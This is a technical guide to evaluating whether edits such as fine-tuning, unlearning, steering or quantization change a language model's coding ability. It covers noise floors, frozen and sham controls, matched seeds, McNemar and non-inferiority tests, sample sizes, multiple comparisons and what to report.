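For coding tests, how often the verdict changes matters more than how often the answer changes. *Large Language Models for Fault Localization* (2025) asked four models to find faulty lines in Java programs, with 13 runs at temperature zero. On one set of programs, 42% to 65% of the cases received at least two different answers, depending on the model. But in *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 6 to 11 versions of the code per experiment at temperature zero, and all of them were correct. The effect on a total score can also be small. In *Dataset-Level Metrics Mask Non-Determinism*, Qwen2.5-7B's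 pass@1 varied with batch size by a standard deviation of 0.6 points on one code test and 1.8 points on the other, and individual answers could change while the total stayed the same.

One way to make inference repeatable is to use float32 for greedy decoding, as *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) recommends. Across 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size, one reasoning model's AIME 2024 accuracy had a standard deviation of up to 9% in bfloat16 and almost zero in float32. According to Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, float32 takes roughly twice the memory and computation. Another way is to use arithmetic routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for a serving program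 that uses such routines.

A brief check may not show whether a setup is repeatable. For one model, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that batching had no effect on texts of 512 tokens, but on texts of 384 tokens, batches of 8 or 16 changed the gap between the leading tokens at more than half of the steps. *CoRun* (2026) validates its method by comparing 32 prompts run alone and in a batch, but it generates at most eight tokens for each. Evaluators should check repeatability on answers as long as the programs in the real test.

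A single greedy answer per problem is not a good measure of skill, even when inference is perfectly repeatable. Even a trivial edit changes the token scores slightly, so the edited model can pick a different token where two are nearly tied, although its skill is the same. Sampling several answers per problem gives a better estimate of skill.

### The frozen control

A frozen control is the original model evaluated a second time, through the same pipeline as the edited model. Since the model is the same, any difference between its two results must come from the measurement, including sampling, inference, and any change in the server or software between the two evaluations. The size of these differences is the noise floor, which a real side effect has to exceed.

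*Phantom Gains* shows that a model's results can differ between evaluations even when the model hasn't been edited. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, on answers it had written itself. They also evaluated a copy without this extra training in the same way. With greedy decoding on 200 problems, that copy appeared to lose the ability to solve 9 problems and gain the ability to solve 6 others between two evaluations. Someone who saw only those counts might conclude that an edit had done more harm than good. The study tested mathematics, not code, so its rates may not carry over to programming.

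To find out whether batching was responsible, they compared repeated greedy runs with up to 64 requests in progress at once and repeated runs with requests sent one at a time. Sending requests one at a time reduced the number of changed verdicts from 16 to 4, so batching caused most of the changes. Because the experiment used a hosted service, other customers' requests may still have shared a batch with theirs.

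Repeated sampling worked much better. Xu and colleagues drew 128 answers per problem and estimated how often the model solved it. A problem changed status only if its solve rate crossed a buffer zone between 41% and 59%, so small movements around 50% didn't count. By this measure, the untrained copy lost one of the 200 problems and gained none. The greedy verdicts were misleading. On one number-theory problem, the model's greedy answer went from right to wrong, even though the model solved the problem in 89.8% of samples at both evaluations.

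The noise was greater on 1,163 problems of medium difficulty, where 18.9% of the greedy verdicts changed for the untrained copy, compared with 0.8% under repeated sampling. Problems that the model solves on only some attempts are the best for detecting an edit's effect, but their verdicts are also the most likely to change by chance.

Knowing the noise floor let Xu and colleagues recognise real damage. On the medium-difficulty problems, models trained with two self-training methods lost 106 and 88 problems, while the untrained copy typically lost 8. The model that lost 106 still improved its average accuracy by 5.6 points because it gained 149 others. Comparing individual problems against a frozen control can therefore reveal losses that the average score would hide.

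The frozen control needs to be evaluated repeatedly. Xu and colleagues took 25 contest problems that the untrained model had failed in all 128 attempts and evaluated it again. It solved 7 of them at least once, so it appeared to have learned them. Requiring two successes instead of one removed all seven, but across all 110 ordered pairs of the model's 11 evaluations, the false-positive rate under this stricter rule was still 5.8%. Estimates of that rate from only four evaluations ranged from 2.2% to 9.8%, and they became reasonably stable only with nine.

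Fewer repeats may be enough for an average pass@1, which is usually less noisy than a count of rare events. Repeats also need little extra work, because every experiment that begins by testing the original model provides one. The control should be evaluated on the same schedule as the edited model. The untrained copy lost 5 of the medium-difficulty problems when Xu and colleagues evaluated it twice, but typically lost 8 when they evaluated it four times, as in the training runs.

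An edit can also change the amount of noise, so the noise floor measured on the original model may be wrong for the edited one. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty trained a model to widen the gap between its two most likely next tokens. Batching then changed 38.1% of its maths answers, down from 53.8%. Running the evaluation two or three times on the edited model as well would reveal a large difference in noise.

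### The sham edit

Comparing an edited model with a frozen, unedited copy doesn't show which part of the edit caused a change. If fine-tuning a model on medical text lowers its coding score, the medical content may be the cause, or any further training at that learning rate may have had the same effect. A sham edit, which uses the same procedure but replaces the target content with something neutral or random, helps show whether the procedure alone lowers the score.

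For fine-tuning, a sham edit might train the model on ordinary text, with the same number of examples, answer lengths and number of training steps as the real edit. For unlearning, it could use a forget set about a harmless subject. For knowledge editing, it could add a random matrix of the same size and form as the real correction. The control run in *Self-Mined Hardness* was a sham edit that left out the adversarial data.

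Kirouane and Petrocheilos used controls of this kind twice. When they trained one model with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers, the share of its answers without the requested final line fell from 24% to 2.5%. A control given random rewards showed no such improvement. Earlier, they had selected 15,607 training examples for the quality of their reasoning and believed that this helped. The average score was 69.5 after training on the selected examples and 69.0 after training on the same number of randomly chosen ones, so the selection had made almost no difference.

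Comparing the edited model with the original measures the total change in coding score, while comparing it with the sham edit estimates how much of that change comes from the target content. Suppose the original scores 60%, the sham edit 57% and the real edit 56%. Users of the edited model lose four points in total, of which three appear to come from the editing procedure and one from the target content. A developer could perhaps recover the three with gentler training, but recovering the last might require a different target. The sham edit must also be neutral with respect to programming, because replacement text that contains code could raise the sham edit's score and make the real edit look worse.

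### Repeating the training

One run of each edit still leaves training randomness uncontrolled. Xu and colleagues trained with three different seeds, the numbers that start a program's random choices, and scored all the runs on the same 175 problems. One self-training method, which trained the model on its own majority answers, gave these results:

| Training seed | Problems lost | Problems gained | Losses per gain | Change in average accuracy |
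|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 20 | 0.55 | +4.0 points |
| 1 | 29 | 19 | 1.53 | −2.8 points |
| 2 | 24 | 18 | 1.33 | −1.0 point |

The method would look beneficial from the first run alone and harmful from the second alone. Another method, which kept only answers known to be correct, varied less, with a ratio between 0.45 and 0.74. The amount of training noise therefore depends on the kind of edit.

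Kirouane and Petrocheilos found even larger swings in average accuracy. They trained one Greek reasoning model three times, changing only the seed, which set the data order and the adapter's starting values. The three runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on 1,000 questions. This 7.7-point range was larger than any effect of data or training method they had measured, and it overturned five conclusions they had already written down. They estimated that the variation between training runs was roughly twice the sampling error. The model used greedy decoding, so sampling error here means the uncertainty from the choice of questions.

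Three runs are too few to estimate that variation precisely. The standard deviation was 4.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.3 to 27.7. Part of the poor result also came from formatting, because 41% of that run's answers lacked the requested final line, compared with 10% and 3% in the others. By contrast, the language the model reasoned in did not change between seeds. An evaluator therefore can't assume that the training noise in one measure applies to another, such as coding.

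Whether repeated training is necessary depends on the question. A company that wants to know whether one finished model is safe to release can test that model many times, because it will not release the other models that training might have produced. The more general claim that a method such as RMU harms coding ability requires several independently trained models. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculated that, at their level of noise, detecting a difference of 6.3 points would take about 11 seeds per version, and detecting 3.2 points about 40.

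### Matched seeds

Matched seeds can reduce the number of training runs needed. The evaluator trains the real edit and the sham edit with the same seed, repeats this with other seeds, and compares the scores within each pair. If an unlucky data order lowers both scores in a pair, subtracting one from the other removes most of its effect.

Let A be the score of the real edit and B the score of the sham edit. The variance of their difference is

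Var(A − B) = σA² + σB² − 2ρσAσB

where σA and σB are the standard deviations of the two scores across seeds. The correlation ρ measures how closely the scores rise and fall together, from −1 to 1. If both standard deviations are 2 points, the variance is 4 + 4 − 8ρ. The table shows the result for three values of ρ. Its last column gives the number of unmatched runs of each edit that would be as precise as five matched pairs.

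| Correlation ρ | Variance of the difference | Standard deviation, one pair | Standard error, five pairs | Equivalent unmatched runs per edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 | 2.83 points | 1.26 points | 5 |
| 0.5 | 4.0 | 2.00 points | 0.89 points | 10 |
| 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.26 points | 0.57 points | 25 |

Pairing runs by seed can make a comparison much more precise. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, compared two government policies in a simulated economy, using 22 seeds for each. The correlations between matched outcomes ranged from 0.68 to 0.99. For one measure of wealth inequality, the matched analysis put the policy's effect between −0.052 and −0.027. Treating the same runs as independent gave a range from −0.097 to 0.018, which includes zero. These results come from an economic simulation, and fine-tuning runs may not be as closely correlated.

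Matching does not change the variance when ρ is zero, and it increases the variance when ρ is negative. At ρ = −0.5, the standard deviation in the example rises to 3.46 points. Matching also has a small disadvantage when there are few seeds, because a paired analysis has fewer independent values for estimating the noise. With five seeds and no correlation, the usual 95% interval would be about 20% wider than in an unmatched analysis. Matching training seeds cannot help in a comparison with the original model, because that model has no new training run to match.

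Using the same seed for the real edit and the sham does not guarantee the same random choices. A seed determines a sequence of random numbers, and a program takes the next number each time it makes a random choice. If the real edit has 1,000 training examples and the sham has 900, the same seed will shuffle them into unrelated orders. If an unlearning method makes one extra random choice at each step, every later choice will use a different number than in the sham run.

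The two runs can share more of their randomness if the evaluator uses separate random number sequences for data order, starting weights and sampling. Both runs can read the order of examples from a saved file. Each request for a sampled answer should have its own seed, based on the problem and attempt number, so that a longer answer to one problem doesn't change the random numbers used for the next. Serving programs such as SGLang allow this. Even then, the two models' answers to a problem have little in common after the first token that differs, because the same random numbers are then applied to different probabilities.

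Training runs can also diverge. Xu and colleagues ran a reinforcement-learning method three times on the same problems, changing the seed for the adapter's starting values, training order and sampling. The first rounds of training data looked almost identical, yet one model collapsed into endless repetition after one update, another after two and the third after three. Paired runs that share only part of their randomness may therefore have little correlation, so the evaluator should calculate ρ from the completed pairs and treat it as a rough estimate when there are only a few.

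### What to match when steering

A steering vector made from average activations requires no training, so there is no data order or starting weight to match. The original and steered models can use the same loaded weights, which rules out a checkpoint mismatch. The baseline should still run through the steering code, with the coefficient set to zero. That code may force the serving software to use different arithmetic routines, and if the baseline were an ordinary run, their effect could be mistaken for the vector's.

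The evaluator can then match each request's sampling seed and each batch's problems across conditions. The evaluator should also insert the real and sham vectors at the same layer and token positions. Random and shuffled vectors can serve as shams if they have the same length as the real one.

The prompts used to create the vector are a remaining source of randomness, since one set of 100 contrasting prompts will give a somewhat different direction from another. To support a claim about the steering method and not just one vector, the evaluator should build several vectors from separate sets of prompts and test each, much as one would repeat a fine-tuning run with different seeds.

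## Calculating whether coding ability changed

After both models have attempted the same problems, the evaluator needs one calculation to test whether the edit changed the score and another to determine how large a loss is consistent with the results. A test can find no clear change even when the results are consistent with a serious loss, as a table from an unlearning study shows.

In *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning*, Tang and Khanna (2026) tested an addition to SimNPO, an existing unlearning method. The addition pushes the model's activations on forget-set examples away from its activations on retain-set examples. They used SimNPO with and without the addition to make a three-billion-parameter Llama model forget facts about fictitious authors, then ran both models on general benchmarks. On HumanEval, the model trained with plain SimNPO solved 74 of the 164 problems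 (0.4512), and the model trained with the addition solved 68 (0.4146). They report this difference as 0.67 standard errors. No difference in their table exceeded 1.2 standard errors, so they describe general capability as preserved.

Both columns of the table report scores for unlearned models, and the table omits the original model. If SimNPO itself had made the model fail ten more problems, both scores would include that loss and comparing them would not reveal it. The comparison only measures the addition's effect on a model that would be unlearned either way.

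### The standard error of a difference

A standard error estimates how far a result would typically move if someone repeated the test. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's problems as a random draw from a much larger set of similar problems, so another draw would give a somewhat different score. If a model answers each of n problems once and solves a share p of them, the standard error of its score is

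SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

The standard error is 3.89 points for a score of 74 out of 164 and 3.85 points for a score of 68. If the two models had attempted separate sets of problems, the standard error of the difference would be √(3.89² + 3.85²) = 5.47 points. The observed difference of 3.66 points is 0.67 standard errors, which matches the published figure, so Tang and Khanna evidently used this unpaired formula.

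The 95% confidence interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, runs from a loss of 14.4 points to a gain of 7.1 points. A loss of 7.3 points fits the data as well as no loss, because the estimate, a loss of 3.66 points, is halfway between them. The row therefore gives no good evidence of whether there was a loss.

Tang and Khanna applied the same standard to gains, so they did not present eight small increases as improvements. They also note that the score on the larger MBPP benchmark fell by only 0.6 points. When MBPP's 500 problems are added to HumanEval's 164, the total solved falls from 298 to 289. The interval narrows to between a loss of 6.7 points and a gain of 4.0, which is still too wide to justify saying that coding ability was "preserved".

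### Pairing the results by problem

The unpaired formula doesn't account for both models being tested on the same problems. A problem that both models fail lowers both scores but doesn't change the difference between them. That difference depends only on the discordant problems, which exactly one model solves. The totals show a net loss of six problems, but many combinations of losses and gains produce that number.

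McNemar's test (McNemar, 1947) uses only the discordant problems, which are those that exactly one of the two models solved. If the models are equally able, each discordant problem is as likely to be a loss as a gain, like the toss of a fair coin. The p-value is the probability, under that assumption, of a split at least as lopsided as the one observed. Suppose six problems were lost and none gained. The chance of six heads in six tosses is 1/64, and the chance of six tails is the same, so the two-sided p-value is 2/64, or about 0.03. If 13 problems were lost and 7 gained, the p-value is 0.26, which is twice the 13% chance of getting 13 or more heads in 20 tosses.

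Pairing also changes the standard error. With b problems lost and c gained out of n, it is

SE = √((b + c) − (b − c)²/n) / n

The table applies both calculations to four ways of losing a net six problems out of 164.

| Lost | Gained | Discordant share | Exact McNemar p | 95% interval for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 3.7% | 0.03 | −6.5 to −0.8 points |
| 7 | 1 | 4.9% | 0.07 | −7.0 to −0.3 points |
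| 13 | 7 | 12.2% | 0.26 | −9.0 to +1.7 points |
| 43 | 37 | 48.8% | 0.58 | −14.3 to +7.0 points |

The last row is roughly what two unrelated models with these scores would produce, and pairing helps very little there. In the row with seven losses and one gain, the interval excludes zero even though the p-value is above 0.05. The interval relies on an approximation that works poorly with only eight discordant problems, so the exact test is safer to rely on. Tang and Khanna's table gives only totals, so readers can't tell whether their result belongs in the top row or a lower one.

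How much pairing helps depends on how alike the models are. *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) used the same formula on 100 questions that models answered before and after fine-tuning. The paired standard errors were 18% to 91% of the unpaired ones.

Larger tests can detect much smaller losses. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki et al., 2026) compared language models with compressed versions that store or process numbers less precisely, using 25,282 questions on reasoning, knowledge, mathematics and instruction following. One compressed version of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.79 points lower than the original. The unpaired formula would give a standard error of 0.44 points, so the loss could be mistaken for chance variation. The paired standard error was 0.19 points, and the p-value was below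 0.0001.

The same study shows why a count of changed verdicts is not enough to tell whether accuracy fell. In that damaged model, 9.0% of the verdicts differed from the original's. In another compressed version, 8.7% differed, but losses and gains balanced, so accuracy did not fall.

Kübler and colleagues use a one-sided McNemar test, which tests only for a drop in score. When the score has fallen, its p-value is half that of the two-sided test. The one-sided test suits a release check in which a gain would not affect the decision. An evaluator who would also report a gain needs the two-sided test, and has to choose which test to use before seeing the results.

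### Showing that a loss is small

McNemar's test assumes that ability did not change, so a small or noisy experiment will usually fail to detect a change. A non-inferiority test instead assumes that the edit caused a loss at least as large as the margin. The evaluator rejects that assumption, and calls the edited model non-inferior, if the one-sided 95% upper limit on the loss is below the margin. This limit is the estimated loss plus 1.645 standard errors. For the HumanEval row and the unpaired standard error, it is 3.66 + 1.645 × 5.47 = 12.7 points, so the result could support only a claim that the loss was smaller than about 13 points.

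A loss can be both real and acceptably small. In one of Kübler and colleagues' comparisons, a compressed 70-billion-parameter model lost 0.29 points, with a standard error of 0.14. The one-sided McNemar p-value was 0.025, which is evidence of a loss. But the upper confidence limit on the loss was about 0.5 points, so the model would have passed a non-inferiority test with a margin of one point.

The test can also be inconclusive. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) compared coding models with their 4-bit compressed versions on 542 tasks, using a margin of three points, or about 16 tasks. After correction for multiple tests, the p-value for non-inferiority was below 0.001 for the three-billion-parameter model but 0.051 for two others. The test narrowly failed to establish that those two lost less than three points, which doesn't mean that they lost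 three points or more.

The margin has to be chosen before the results are known. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) recommends basing it on the smallest difference of practical interest or on a previously stated tolerance, and the US Food and Drug Administration expects the same of non-inferiority trials. The paper uses a margin of two points for accuracy and advises a smaller one where mistakes are more serious. *PRISM* (2026), a study of changes to the activations of tool-using models, added a seven-point margin at a reviewer's suggestion after its main results were known. It labels the analysis exploratory and warns that nobody had established seven points as negligible. Such a result should be presented this way, because anyone who has seen an upper limit can pick a margin just above it.

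If an unnoticed gain would also matter, the evaluator should instead test equivalence with two one-sided tests, one to rule out a loss as large as the margin and the other to rule out a gain that large.

### How many problems the test needs

The required number of problems follows from the same reasoning. Score each lost problem as −1, each gained problem as +1 and every other problem as 0. If losses and gains are equally likely, the average is zero and the variance is simply the share of discordant problems, d. For a margin m, a 5% error rate and an 80% chance of passing when the edit has done no harm, the test needs about

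n ≈ 6.18 × d / m²

problems. The 6.18 is (1.645 + 0.842)², where 1.645 comes from the 5% error rate and 0.842 from the 80% chance of passing. With 10% discordant problems and a margin of three points, n is 6.18 × 0.10 / 0.03², or about 690. The table gives other cases, rounded to the nearest ten.

| Discordant share | 5-point margin | 3-point margin | 2-point margin | 1-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
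| 5% | 120 | 340 | 770 | 3,090 |
| 10% | 250 | 690 | 1,550 | 6,180 |
| 20% | 490 | 1,370 | 3,090 | 12,370 |

If the original and edited models get different results on 10% of problems, the smallest loss that can be ruled out with HumanEval's 164 problems is about six points. HumanEval+ and MBPP+ together have 542 problems, which lowers this to 3.4 points, and adding BigCodeBench's 1,140 problems lowers it to 1.9. With the 131 agent tasks in the frontier set, the smallest loss that could be ruled out is about seven points, or ten if the models got different results on a fifth of the tasks.

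These figures assume that the edit did no harm. If the true loss is half the margin, the test needs four times as many problems because the distance between the loss and the margin is half as large. With a two-point margin and 10% discordance, an evaluator who expects a one-point loss needs about 6,200 problems, compared with 1,550 if they expect no loss.

The discordant share has to be guessed in advance, and the frozen control gives a starting point. In the *Phantom Gains* experiment, 15 of 200 greedy maths verdicts (7.5%) changed with no edit. Kübler and colleagues saw changes of 1.3% to 2.8% when they reran a model or served it differently, and 3% to 13% in most of their compressed models. Changes reached 21% in a model that had lost half the weights in many of its layers and then been retrained.

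Kübler and colleagues also found a way to save computing time. They ran the original model ten times on a set of 12,032 exam questions, and 5,604 of them got the same verdict every time. Dropping those questions would have removed nearly half the work while keeping 86% to 89% of the discordant questions in two later comparisons. However, scores on the shortened test are on a different scale. If half the questions are dropped and all the losses remain, a three-point loss becomes a six-point loss, so the margin has to double too.

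### Several answers per problem

With ten sampled answers per problem, the original model might pass a problem 7 times and the edited model 5 times. McNemar's test can't use these counts, because it needs a single pass or fail for each model on each problem. Entering the answers as 1,640 separate pairs would be a mistake, because ten answers to one problem provide little evidence about how the model would do on other problems.

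Instead, the evaluator averages each model's results within each problem and subtracts one average from the other. In this example the problem contributes a difference of −0.2. The standard error of the average difference is the standard deviation of all 164 differences divided by √164. If the edited model lost 1.5 points on average and the differences had a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error would be 1.56 points and the non-inferiority limit would be 4.1 points. For a p-value, Kübler and colleagues recommend a permutation test. In its usual paired form, a computer randomly swaps the two models' scores within each problem, repeats this thousands of times, and counts how often the shuffled difference is at least as large as the real one.

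Miller's framework shows how much the extra answers help. With K answers from each model, the variance of the average difference is

(ω² + σA²/K + σB²/K) / n

where ω² measures how much the true change in solve rate varies between problems, and σA² and σB² are the average variances of a single answer around each model's solve rate. Taking more samples shrinks the terms divided by K and leaves ω² alone.

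The choice of problems is often the main source of noise in a single model's score. *CRUXEval* (2024) estimates this noise at about 1.5 points for its 800 problems, compared with 0.2 points from sampling answers. But the same problems tend to be hard for the edited model and the original, so most of the noise from the choice of problems cancels when the evaluator subtracts one score from the other. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that pairing results by problem can let evaluators detect differences several times smaller, especially where most of the noise comes from sampling answers.

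Suppose the original and edited models' solve rates are each spread evenly from 0 to 1, with a correlation of 0.95 between them. Then ω² is 1/120, while the sampling variance of a single answer averages 1/6 for each model. With one sample per problem, 164 problems could rule out only losses of 11 points or more. Ten samples per problem would lower this threshold to 4.0 points, and unlimited samples would lower it to 1.8. Real solve rates usually cluster near 0 and 1, so sampling noise is smaller and extra samples help less.

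In a planning example, Miller assumes that two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, as they might if the models came from different companies, and that there is no sampling noise. He calculates that a two-sided test needs about 969 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference. The correct number is about 730. Miller uses 1/9 for the variance of the difference between the scores, but it should be 1/12 because each score has a variance of 1/12 and their correlation is 0.5.

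Greedy decoding does not solve the problem of sampling noise. Miller considers true-or-false questions with solve rates spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature zero, every rate becomes 0 or 1, so the variance between questions triples from 1/12 to 1/4. This equals the total variance from sampling one answer per question, but with greedy decoding the evaluator can't reduce it by taking more samples per question.

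### Related problems

All these formulas assume that problems are independent, but in many coding tests they aren't. MultiPL-E repeats each problem in several programming languages, CRUXEval has two questions about each function, and the 1,033 single-line gaps in HumanEval-Infilling come from at most 164 programs. If an edit damages a model's ability to solve one problem, the model may fail every version of it.

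Clustered standard errors allow for this. The evaluator subtracts the overall average difference from each problem's difference, adds up the results within each group of related problems, squares each group's total, sums the squares, takes the square root and divides by n. Losses concentrated in certain groups then produce a larger standard error than the same losses scattered at random. In Miller's measurements on Anthropic models, the adjustment raised the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 points on MGSM, which asks the same maths questions in ten languages. On a reading test with many questions per passage, the standard error tripled. For MultiPL-E in two languages, the adjustment would raise the standard error by 41% if every problem changed in the same way in both, because 320 results would then provide only as much information as 160.

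The non-inferiority test also works with clustered data, and *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) derives a version for comparing two models on the same data. The method becomes unreliable when there are few clusters. SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks come from only 12 projects, so an evaluator should also show the result for each project. HumanEval+ adds tests to HumanEval without adding problems, so counting both in one total would count every problem twice.

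### Many benchmarks at once

Each additional benchmark increases the probability of a false alarm. If an edit changed nothing and the evaluator ran 13 independent tests at the 5% level, the probability of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95¹³, or 49%. The risk is somewhat lower for Tang and Khanna's 13 metrics because they come from eight benchmarks, some scored in several ways, and so are not fully independent.

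The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. *When Informal Text Breaks NLI* (2026) made 30 comparisons with McNemar's test, so it required a p-value below 0.05/30, or 0.0017. Holm's method gives the same protection against false positives and misses fewer real differences. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on until a p-value exceeds its threshold. With p-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.03 and 0.20, only 0.004 is significant under Bonferroni, because the threshold is 0.0125. Under Holm, 0.015 is also significant, because the second threshold is 0.0167.

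Either correction makes real damage harder to detect. At a threshold of 0.0017, an edited model that solved no new problems would have to fail 11 that the original solved before the difference counted as significant. That is a poor tradeoff when looking for side effects, so it is better to name one main outcome in advance and treat results on the other benchmarks as leads to follow up.

The main outcome can combine several benchmarks, and Kübler and colleagues describe three ways to do this. Their pooled test adds up the losses and gains from all the benchmarks and works best when damage is widespread. Their "max drop" test looks for damage confined to one benchmark, such as a loss of Rust alone. It finds the benchmark with the most lopsided losses and uses simulated coin tosses to estimate how often chance would produce losses as lopsided in any of the benchmarks. Fisher's method combines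 the separate p-values and is a compromise between the other two. The choice of method can determine whether a drop counts as statistically significant. For one compressed model, the pooled test gave a p-value of 0.21, while the other two methods gave 0.01. Pooling also gives more weight to large benchmarks. BigCodeBench would supply 68% of the problems if it were pooled with HumanEval+ and MBPP+.

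If the claim is that the edit stayed within the non-inferiority margin on every benchmark, each test can keep the full 5% significance level, because the claim fails if any one test fails. However, requiring every test to pass makes a harmless edit more likely to fail. With six independent benchmarks and an 80% chance of passing each, a harmless edit would pass all six only 26% of the time.

### Seeds as the unit of replication

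The calculations so far apply to one edited model. When the claim is about an editing method, the calculation has to use one number per training run, no matter how many problems each model attempted.

The evaluator calculates the difference in coding score between the real and sham edits for each matched seed, or between each edited model and the original. The evaluator then usually runs a paired t-test, which divides the average difference by its standard error and accounts for the small number of runs. The 95% confidence interval extends 4.30 standard errors on either side of the average difference with three seeds and 2.78 with five, compared with 1.96 for a large sample.

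Tang and Khanna repeated their main comparison with three seeds. Their addition raised a combined score for forgetting and retention by 0.097, 0.103 and 0.100, which is convincing even with so few runs. The HumanEval figures lack this support because they come from a single evaluation of one pair of models.

Results from three seeds are much less conclusive when the runs disagree. *Decomposing Evolutionary Mixture-of-LoRA Architectures* (Kumaresan, 2026) removed one part of a training method and measured how well the models predicted text. The changes for the three seeds were +3.18%, −1.65% and +0.20%, which give a 95% confidence interval of about −5.5% to +6.6%. Kumaresan withdrew an earlier claim about this part of the method and now says the experiment is too small to show whether it has an effect.

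A t-test also assumes that the differences roughly follow a bell curve, but results from training runs don't always do so. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, trained a model 16 times with random rewards, starting from 13.5% accuracy on arithmetic problems. The average gain was 4.5 points, but one run reached 80% accuracy. That run accounts for more than nine-tenths of the total gain, and the other 15 improved by about 0.4 points on average.

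A sign-flip test does not assume that the differences follow a bell curve. If the edit has no effect, each seed's difference is as likely to be negative as positive. The evaluator lists every possible combination of signs, and the p-value is the fraction of combinations that give an average at least as far from zero as the real one. With n seeds there are 2ⁿ combinations. Even when every seed's score changes in the same direction, two combinations are this extreme (all positive and all negative), so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/2ⁿ. This is 0.25 for three seeds, 0.0625 for five and 0.031 for six, so a two-sided test cannot fall below 0.05 with fewer than six seeds, however large the effect. With three to five seeds, the evaluator has to rely on the t-test's assumption or just report each seed's result.

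### What to report

To repeat the calculation, a reader needs four counts for each benchmark: the problems that both models solved, that neither solved, that only the original model solved, and that only the edited model solved. If the models were sampled several times per problem, the reader instead needs a file that lists each problem with each model's number of attempts and passes. The file should also mark which problems belong to the same group.

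The report should state the margin, the main outcome, whether the test is one-sided or two-sided, and when the evaluator fixed each. It should also state how many benchmarks the evaluator ran, including any left out of the results, and how the analysis corrected for multiple comparisons. If the claim concerns a method, the report needs to include the score from every training seed. According to a checklist in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026), authors should explain which source of variation an error bar covers, how they calculated it, what assumptions they made, and whether it shows a standard deviation or a standard error.

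Missing results also need an explanation. In *Code Isn't Memory*, Bhola, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) ran a coding agent with and without a search tool, alongside a rival agent, on 91 software tasks. All three setups produced valid results on only 75 of them. They state how many pairs of results each statistical test used and publish a record of every excluded run. Reporting exclusions matters even more after an edit, because if the edited model gets stuck more often and the evaluator drops the runs that timed out, the exclusions will hide part of the damage.

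Miller suggests reporting the number of questions, the standard error of each score, the difference between the models, the paired standard error of that difference, and the correlation between the models' results. For Tang and Khanna's HumanEval row, the correlation alone would have been enough to recover the missing counts of problems lost and gained. A correlation of 0.93 would mean that the extended method lost six problems and gained none, while 0.75 would mean that it lost 13 and gained seven.

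## What fine-tuning does to coding ability

Fine-tuning a model for a purpose other than coding can leave its coding ability almost intact or damage it badly. The outcome depends on the training data and on settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights.

### How training on one task weakens another

A language model uses many of the same weights to write Python and to answer chemistry questions. Training on chemistry changes those weights to improve the chemistry answers. Unless the training data also includes code, nothing in the training corrects changes that make the model worse at Python. Researchers call a severe loss of earlier skills catastrophic forgetting.

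Fine-tuning can also change the style of a model's answers. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example answers token by token, so it picks up their length, layout and tone along with their content. A model trained on chatty explanations may start putting prose in the middle of its programs, which then fail to run.

Either change shifts the model's output distribution, the probabilities it gives to the possible answers to a prompt. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, measured this drift with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

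KL(π₀ ‖ π) = Σ π₀(y|x) ln [π₀(y|x) / π(y|x)]

Here x is a prompt, the sum runs over the possible answers y, and π₀ and π are the probabilities that the original and edited models give to each answer. Suppose a question has two equally good answers and the original model gives each of them half the time. If the edited model gives the first answer 90% of the time, the divergence is 0.51, and at 99% it is 1.61, although the edited model is no more accurate than the original in either case.

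Shenfeld and colleagues averaged the divergence over prompts from the new task and compared it with the loss on old tasks. In a small image-recognition experiment, the divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of how much the weights had changed accounted for 34% to 58%. Training steps that moved the output distribution further also tended to cause more forgetting, which helps explain why a high learning rate is risky. In language models, the divergence accounted for 71% of the variation. An evaluator can calculate the divergence without running any coding tests, but it leaves too much of the variation unexplained to replace those tests.

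### Instruction tuning and infilling

Instruction tuning turns a base model into one that follows instructions, through supervised fine-tuning on requests paired with good answers. Chang and colleagues compared seven base coding models, four from the Qwen2.5-Coder family and three from DeepSeek-Coder, with the instruct versions their developers released. They used three infilling tests and two completion tests. In the completion tests, the model continues a program from a written description. SAFIM, the largest infilling test, has 17,720 gaps in four programming languages. ClassEval removes single lines or whole methods from Python classes.

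The table shows the Qwen scores before and after instruction tuning, in per cent.

| Size | HumanEval-Infilling | SAFIM | ClassEval infilling | BigCodeBench completion | ClassEval completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 43.4 → 61.9 | 39.6 → 40.2 | 74.9 → 67.4 | 26.2 → 29.6 | 37.9 → 48.7 |
| 7B | 71.0 → 61.9 | 48.0 → 46.4 | 79.9 → 74.9 | 39.7 → 46.5 | 35.9 → 58.3 |
| 14B | 73.3 → 54.9 | 62.9 → 55.3 | 82.5 → 78.8 | 51.8 → 57.5 | 36.1 → 63.6 |
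| 32B | 73.0 → 70.3 | 69.7 → 57.4 | 84.2 → 80.1 | 54.6 → 59.9 | 54.8 → 59.6 |

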